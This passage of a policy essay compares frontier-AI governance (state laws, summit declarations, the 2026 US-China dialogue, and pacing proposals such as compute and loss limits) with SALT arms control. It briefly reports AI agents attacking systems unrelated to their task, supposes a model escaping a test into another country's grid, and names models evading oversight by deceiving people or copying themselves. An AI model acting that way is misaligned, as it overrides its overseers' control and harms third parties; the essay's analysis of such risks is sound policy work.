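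New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The legislature originally passed a version that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the prohibition. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on inspection. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

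These laws bind companies more tightly on procedure and honesty than the pledges did. A company can no longer quietly stop publishing a framework or ignore the one it has. SB 53 requires a company that significantly changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, but it would have had to justify the change publicly.

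The California and New York laws are hardly stricter than the voluntary pledges about what a company may build. They let each developer choose its own thresholds and decide what to do when it reaches them, so a company can comply with a framework that would never require it to stop. In SALT's terms, the states have improved verification without setting a ceiling. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may also encourage vaguer ones, since a precise promise is easier to break.

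Whether a company has complied with its safety framework can depend on the wording, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for the coding model, which the company treated as high-risk for hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the language was ambiguous. SB 53 made the complaint an allegation of lawbreaking, when under voluntary pledges alone it would only have been embarrassing. However, OpenAI had written the rule in question and could change it.

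A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 classifies as a large developer, so it would not deter a company that expected to lose more by delaying a release. But being found in violation could cost a company more than the fine, because the finding would help plaintiffs in a negligence suit and alarm investors.

Congress could also override the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, while placing binding requirements on large frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a similar exchange in a Senate draft that September. The federal government would have gained the power to block a dangerous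 model, which no state law provides, and the states would have lost their own AI laws. The three proposals before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

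## AI summit declarations and competition between states

Governments have also made voluntary promises about AI. They issued declarations at four international summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China started a separate dialogue. Like SALT's critics, critics of the summits say that governments display cooperation while competing as hard as before, and some suspect that this display also made the competition more respectable.

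### The four declarations

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments including the United States and China gave the starkest warning. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models, and worried especially about hacking, biotechnology and models that people could not control. But they resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, to support a research network and to write policies that could differ from country to country. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

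The Seoul summit was more specific, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, but China signed neither. The ministers named two severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

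The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, contains no thresholds, although France had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Its signatories noted the earlier voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Their main priorities were access to AI, jobs, energy use and keeping markets open to new firms. In New Delhi, governments mostly took note of projects to spread AI tools, skills and research, according to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. They described almost all of these as voluntary.

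| Summit | Severe risks named | What governments undertook | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Study the risks, write national policies, support a research network | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight | Work on risk thresholds before Paris; share testing methods | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; not China |
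| Paris, 2025 | None | Study AI's effects on energy and jobs; support AI in the public interest | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Take note of voluntary projects on access, skills, science and energy | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

Counting plurals and compounds, the word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi one. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text. The number of signatories more than tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, which suggests that the governments gained support partly by asking for less.

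None of the four declarations limited what a country or company could build. SALT did set limits, though critics could complain that they were too loose. In Seoul, companies promised to stop work on a model under certain conditions, but no government did.

### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris for what seem to have been nearly opposite reasons. The British government said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. The Americans had insisted beforehand that it should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, according to a Times report cited in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended the summit, wrote this 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. Vice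 President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

The final statement left out existential risk but mentioned the United Nations and the environment. Many people in Paris also thought its language on diversity and inclusion had put the Americans off. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Paris list.

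The United States and Britain had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and their refusal to sign in Paris shows that they no longer agreed on what the summits were for. It is poor evidence that the Paris statement was too demanding, since the statement did not oblige anyone to restrain AI development. Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later, when the text contained even less about risk.

### Spectacle and national competition

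The best-developed criticism of the summits came before Paris, from Raluca Csernatoni, who studies security and emerging technology at Carnegie Europe. In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), she wrote that summits risked becoming a "governance spectacle", in which symbolic gestures hide the lack of enforceable rules. The arms race in her title is mainly a contest to write the rules, in which governments, international organisations and technology companies each promote standards that suit their own interests. Hosting a summit is one way to promote them.

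She also feared a race to the bottom, because without binding rules governments and companies could put technological superiority ahead of ethics. She was arguing that the summits failed to prevent competition in AI, which is a weaker claim than that they encouraged it. She called Bletchley an essential first step and thought later summits could still push for binding treaties.

*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, comes closer to the stronger claim. It accuses President Emmanuel Macron of turning a safety meeting into a showcase for French industry. Participants heard repeated promotion of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former digital minister, and talk of France being "back in the AI race". Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

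If the summits normalised national competition in this way, we would expect governments to have used them to present larger AI industries as a contribution to the common good, and there are plenty of signs that they did. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose the name AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. The New Delhi summit ended with a $200 billion boost for India, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. NewsX reported that India's technology minister put the infrastructure commitments alone at more than $250 billion.

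These figures do not show how much money the summits attracted. Companies and presidents often save announcements for publicized events, so a summit may change the date of an investment without changing its size. To show that a summit did more than affect timing, a critic would need an example of a project that investors approved because of the summit, or of a planned restriction that a government dropped because of what happened there. Neither Csernatoni nor Transformer offers one.

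### Which came first

Competition between states was well under way before the first summit, at Bletchley. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year before the summit. The Bletchley Declaration cites the "acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason for urgency.

A rough comparison between countries that hosted summits and countries that did not makes it very unlikely that summits were a major cause of the race. The United States had hosted none, yet Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after Paris that investors had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure there alone over the previous few months. China, its nearest rival, had not hosted one either. Both countries have much larger AI industries than hosts such as France or India for reasons unrelated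 to summits, so the comparison cannot rule out a small effect on the hosts.

Even the critics' accounts mostly suggest that competition between states weakened the declarations, rather than the reverse. Transformer blamed "national self-interest" for derailing the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the organisers in Paris were adapting to political realities after the American election of November 2024.

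The election explains Vance's speech and probably the American refusal, but it does not fully explain why the French organisers played down safety in favour of economic growth. Csernatoni had already noticed them doing so in an article published on 7 October 2024, a month before Americans voted. France had its own reasons, since it had a promising AI company and wanted investment.

A different country led each summit and could rename it, choose the speakers and draft the declaration. No permanent body was responsible for the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on, so the next host could leave them out. The summits therefore seem to have harmed their own safety agenda more than the wider balance between caution and competition.

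The promise was still of some use to critics, much as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been, because they could judge later statements against it. Transformer compared the Paris statement with what governments had promised in Seoul, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

### The scientific report and the safety institutes

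Defenders of the summits point to their lasting results. At Bletchley, governments backed an international report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, would lead the report. It also said that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and does its own research.

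An interim version of the report was ready for Seoul and the full version for Paris, and a second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. In Seoul, governments also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The statement setting out this plan mentions sharing information about models' capabilities, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together.

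Governments need this practical work for any later agreement, because two countries can't agree to restrict models with a dangerous capability unless they agree on how to measure it. SALT's negotiators had to define an ICBM before their successors could cut the warheads ICBMs carried, and a common test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could serve a similar purpose. The institutes also proved more durable than the declarations. In 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing models.

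It is less clear that the work has restrained anyone. The declarations said less about risk at each successive summit, while the scientific evidence became more detailed. In Paris, the organisers moved discussion of the new report to a back room, and researchers hurriedly booked hotels around the city to present their work on security threats. Governments may still prefer to talk about investment even when they have a shared assessment of the danger.

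The summits had mixed success in bringing rivals together. Ó hÉigeartaigh praised Britain and France for bringing American and Chinese officials to the same meetings. He noted that experts from China's new AI safety association came to Paris and called for cooperation. But China did not sign in Seoul, where governments made their most detailed plans, and the network of institutes developed mainly among American allies.

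Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in the RUSI commentary that a single summit could not cover extreme risks, economic growth and social harms without producing a watered-down result. He proposed separate channels for security, limited to the most advanced models, rather than asking India to restore Bletchley's agenda. The Americans might accept these channels more readily because they would not require broad regulation, and rivals could begin with shared threats, such as criminals using AI to attack infrastructure. The American and Chinese governments took a similar approach in 2026, although there is no evidence that they got the idea from the summits. Their officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

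### The US-China dialogue of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept American chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later.

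By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The repost *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Donald Trump had recently started using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that the talks cover only machines more capable than people.

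ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese and US governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders would use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

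Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Both points were still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes (2026) added in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

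Bessent had raised expectations for the November round in a speech on the 10th. He said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not offer to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's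 report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no comment from him on the exchange of testing methods that he had expected ten days earlier.

The military understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding also covers conventional operations, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

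### Safer competition

The dialogue and the incident channel restrain nothing by the test used for SALT, because they set no ceiling on models, computing power or spending, and each country can build whatever it would have built anyway. The military understanding might restrain a government, but only if that government had wanted to start a major operation without any human decision. Few leaders would want to give up that much control, and neither government has published a plan to do so.

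The wording that Bessent reported could also be satisfied with very little human involvement. An officer who takes ten minutes to approve 100 targets chosen by a model spends six seconds on each, yet a human has still taken part. Neither country could check the other's compliance from a distance, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show whether a person made a decision or merely confirmed one.

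Thomas Schelling would not have dismissed the talks for these reasons, since he did not think arms control had to reduce weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line that removed no missiles but let them communicate quickly. A similar channel for AI could help Chinese leaders decide whether they were facing an accident or an attack if a model escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems.

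A hypothetical example shows the channel's value and its limits. Suppose that of 100 such intrusions, 20 are deliberate attacks and 80 are accidents. With no other information, the victim should put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. Now suppose the other government honestly reports three-quarters of the accidents. An alert then means the intrusion was certainly an accident. But 20 accidents go unreported along with the 20 attacks, so if no alert comes, the chance of an attack rises to 50 per cent.

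The channel is less reassuring if a government can lie. If it passes off half of its attacks as accidents, 10 of the 70 alerts the victim receives, or about 14 per cent, conceal an attack. When no alert comes, the chance of an attack is one in three. An alert still lowers suspicion, but only modestly. The channel therefore works best when governments learn of accidents quickly and report nearly all of them. That would require AI companies to tell their own governments first, and governments to admit failures that their rivals could exploit.

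Critics could accept all this and still object that a safer race is easier to continue. The timing gives them some support, since the September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter AI regulation, and Trump said during the same summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But he had opposed such rules before, and there is no sign that the dialogue changed his mind or persuaded anyone in Congress to drop a bill. The charge that SALT legitimized the arms race had the same weakness.

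The talks did not soften the competition either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies had been renting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

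The United States can restrict chips more easily than any other part of the competition, and it has done so alone. Nixon and Kissinger at first kept a MIRV test ban out of the SALT talks because the United States was ahead in MIRVs. Its lead in chips gives it a similar reason to leave them out of AI talks. But leaving out MIRVs let both superpowers add warheads, whereas American export controls are meant to hold China back while the United States continues to build.

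Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The phrase is familiar from the nuclear talks, but Xi applied it to the whole relationship, including trade. The incident channel is the part of their AI agreement closest to the older idea of crisis stability. Officials could make the channel more useful, without limiting any model, by agreeing on which incidents they must report and how soon.

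## How far the SALT comparison fits proposals to slow frontier AI

The Shenzhen talks left both countries free to build any models they liked. Proposals to limit AI development came mostly from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published two essays on slowing down, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits on training. Members of Congress drafted bills, and campaigns such as Team Human called for an international slowdown or a halt.

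In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its own successors faster (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wanted to place outside evaluators in every company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

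In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Two would limit development directly, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported, and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

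Pachocki's limits would apply to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about what comes next as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the logarithm of that number, about 0.7. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies could use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He expected models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI better. His example of a milestone for that progress was a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

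The three bills before Congress in December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's plan because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

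| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would impose the limit | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to control the pace | Governments | Unspecified |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | Anthropic now; Congress later | The end of the period |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training and deployment | Congress | Matching gains in safety and security |
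| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers | An agreed advance in monitoring |
| MONITOR Act | Release | US regulator | The regulator's approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities | US government | The government's decision |
| Davidmanheim's halt | All training | Unspecified | Agreement on rules |

SALT's Interim Agreement had an expiry date, so both governments knew when their obligations would end. Pachocki's limits would last until researchers reached the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies that reached the limit would have to stop indefinitely or accept weaker evidence. Anthropic's earlier changes to its own thresholds suggest that they would accept the weaker evidence.

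### Fixed ceilings and fast growth

A fixed ceiling behaves differently when the thing it limits is growing quickly. Suppose a company uses an amount of computing power *x*, its use grows by a factor *g* each year, and the ceiling is *c*. After *t* years it uses *x* × *g*^*t*. The ceiling starts to bind when this equals *c*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*c*/*x*)/ln(*g*) years.

If the ceiling is ten times current use and use quadruples every year, use will reach the ceiling in about 1.7 years. Doubling the ceiling would delay this by only six months.

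SALT's ceilings took much longer to bind than a similar cap on AI computing power would. In 1979 the limit on MIRVed ICBMs still allowed the Soviet Union to expand its force of these missiles by 35 per cent, which took about four years. A company whose computing power quadruples every year would grow by the same percentage in 11 weeks.

One of the main criticisms of SALT, that its limits were too high to restrain much, is weaker when applied to AI. A limit far above current levels may restrain nothing in its first year, but it will restrain a fast-growing company soon afterwards if the company keeps to it. The company may also find such a limit easy to promise, because it won't have to hold back until later. By then it will have raised money and ordered chips in the expectation of further growth, so it will have strong reasons to ask for a higher limit.

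The pace of growth can also change after the parties set a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. At the older rate, models would have taken over two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best current model's log-perplexity, but at the newer rate they would take less than four months.

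Slow legislation is a problem for the same reason. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If computing power quadruples each year, companies would have eight times as much by then.

A waiting period does not become obsolete in this way. Suppose researchers need 90 days to develop each new model with the help of the last. A 14-day wait would stretch this to 104 days and cut the number of new models per year by 13 per cent. A 75-day wait would cut it by 45 per cent. If AI shortened the research to 30 days, even the 14-day wait would cut the pace by about a third. These are upper estimates, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The wait also does not limit how much better each new model is.

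### Why a compute ceiling leaks

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of AI development to count, because it depends on chips that companies have to buy, house and supply with electricity. But better algorithms let a company get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

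A ceiling on compute would slow AI development considerably but not stop it, because capability depends roughly on compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency would keep improving. If compute quadruples every year and efficiency improves 2.8 times, the product grows about 11-fold a year and reaches ten times its starting level in less than one year. If a ceiling stops the growth in compute, the product still grows 2.8-fold a year and reaches that level in 2.2 years.

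It is uncertain how far better algorithms would offset a limit on compute. Testing new algorithms also takes compute, so a tight ceiling on all of a company's computing would slow algorithmic progress too. Automated research could speed it up again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

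The legal framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 has a similar weakness, although it uses compute to decide which models need testing rather than to cap them. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a company could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about an eighth of the compute and escape the rule. Anthropic expected something like this, and The Decoder reported that the company wanted to review the criteria every year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

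A ceiling on individual training runs lets companies keep improving their algorithms. Stein-Perlman considered this a fundamental flaw because a company could save up its discoveries and apply them all when the limit ended. If efficiency doubled every eight months, then after a two-year ceiling the company could train a model equivalent to one trained with eight times as much compute, without buying more chips. He added that if China stole the discoveries, the United States would probably end its restraint immediately.

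His preferred remedy is a cap on compute for research as well as training. Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to work out what such a cap should count in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They would rather classify some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. SALT II's negotiators made the same choice when they counted every launcher of a type tested with MIRVs as MIRVed. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but Westover and Sheffield want to leave companies compute for safety work and for serving outside users.

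### What to count

SALT limited launchers partly because satellites could count them, and competition moved to warheads. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, predicted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a limit on pretraining loss would have a similar effect. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns in this second stage.

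Kaplan compared several OpenAI models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's argument, made before anyone had agreed to a limit on AI, is the same one Gerard Smith made about MIRVs in 1969.

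Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI made most of its progress between them after pretraining, so a company could have complied with a loss limit set near GPT-4's level and still produced far more capable models. But no limit caused this shift, so although it shows that reinforcement learning can substitute for pretraining, it doesn't show that a limit would make companies rely more on reinforcement learning.

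Companies could also manipulate the unit. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their numbers, because each breaks text into pieces called tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company's software splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A common limit of 0.60 would stop only the second company.

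Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a token limit that ignored this difference would constrain Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. It is probably easier than defining a heavy missile, since both companies could run their models on the same text and report the total number of tokens. But each company has an interest in which measure the other accepts, as the US and Soviet governments did in April 1970.

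Kaplan would instead track several measures together: loss, a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed further measures, including how a company divides its compute. Using a combination of measures leaves fewer ways around a limit, though it also gives companies more to argue about.

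### Private companies, antitrust and regulatory capture

The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they limited at SALT, but private companies build most frontier AI. An agreement among those companies to slow down would be legally risky, because agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce are highly suspect under American competition law, even when the rivals have a good reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

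In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop some of its work and notify the others, who would also pause related research. They thought the scheme promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually. That would be legally safer than a signed agreement, although a court might still ask whether the companies had an understanding.

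A law would remove most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same statute need no agreement with each other. Congress can order American companies to accept inspectors and punish them if they refuse, which neither superpower could do to the other under SALT. But it has no such power over Chinese companies.

When the companies ask for a law, they face the opposite objection, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been accused of this before for supporting regulation. Critics usually argue that small companies cannot afford the testing, audits and lawyers that large ones can. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds largely address this concern, since most start-ups fall far below them. A common ceiling could even help weaker competitors catch up while the leaders waited.

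The objection is more serious when it concerns who chooses the measures. Anthropic and OpenAI know far more than Congress about what their next models will do, so they could recommend limits that leave their plans intact, as the governments did at Vladivostok. Amodei's position on other laws counts somewhat against this suspicion. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company looking mainly for protection would probably have asked for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

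### Checking compliance

Satellites can find large data centres as they once found missile silos, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A halt to AI training would therefore be harder to check than the freeze Gerard Smith proposed in 1969, unless it also shut down the commercial services that use the same chips.

Mauricio Baker was moderately hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that governments could reduce the problems of checking an AI treaty to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, if they prepared in advance. They would need ways to check what chips were doing without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could quickly extend once they had the political will.

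The first inspections inside a company show how hard it is to protect secrets. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers go faster.

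Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory of arms control fits this situation well, because the openness that would expose cheating would also help a rival. Within one country, a trusted evaluator can avoid this problem by seeing the evidence and reporting only the result. China is unlikely to accept an American nonprofit in that role, and the United States would not accept a Chinese one.

The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, argues that Amodei's coalition of democracies is too narrow for a danger on the scale he describes. It recommends a United Nations verification process that draws on arms control experience, and an international body to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The argument resembles Alva Myrdal's complaint that the superpowers were settling matters that endangered everyone. The proposal would give countries without frontier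 AI companies a say, but it depends on the United States and China accepting the body's authority.

Inspectors would also have to deal with copying, a problem that SALT's negotiators did not face. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, whereas a government that wants another missile has to build it. A limit on training does not limit how many copies run, or who runs them if the weights are stolen.

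### Military and commercial value

Missiles earned nothing for the governments that owned them, so a limit could save money, as the cuts to Safeguard did. A company under a limit on AI loses sales and may lose its position in the industry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei's reason, according to Parekh, is that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

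Slowing AI could also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of a year's delay, which could not be said of a year's delay in building the MX missile. Disarmers could argue that money saved on missiles would do more good elsewhere, but advocates of an AI halt have to show that the danger outweighs the benefits they would postpone.

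AI has military value too, so a government may hesitate to slow its own companies for fear of a rival. But a single model may write software, help with medical research and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. SALT's negotiators could limit long-range missiles without restricting civilian industry, but an equivalent rule for a general-purpose model is hard to write.

### Whether AI has a balance of retaliation

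Jeremy Stone argued in 1979 that once each superpower could reliably destroy the other after being attacked, it had little use for more warheads. AI has no obvious equivalent of this saturation point. Each more capable model may bring further commercial and military advantages, so companies and governments have no natural place to stop.

The best-known attempt to find a counterpart is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", on the model of mutual assured destruction, and thought the threat could discourage states from racing for dominance.

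The comparison is weak on the most important point, which is when a government would act. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can recognise, but sabotage would have to come before a rival finished its model, at a moment that depended on secret and uncertain estimates of the rival's progress. A government that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its data centres or finish faster, and one that feared losing its chance to sabotage a rival would have reason to attack early. Schelling wanted arms control to remove these pressures.

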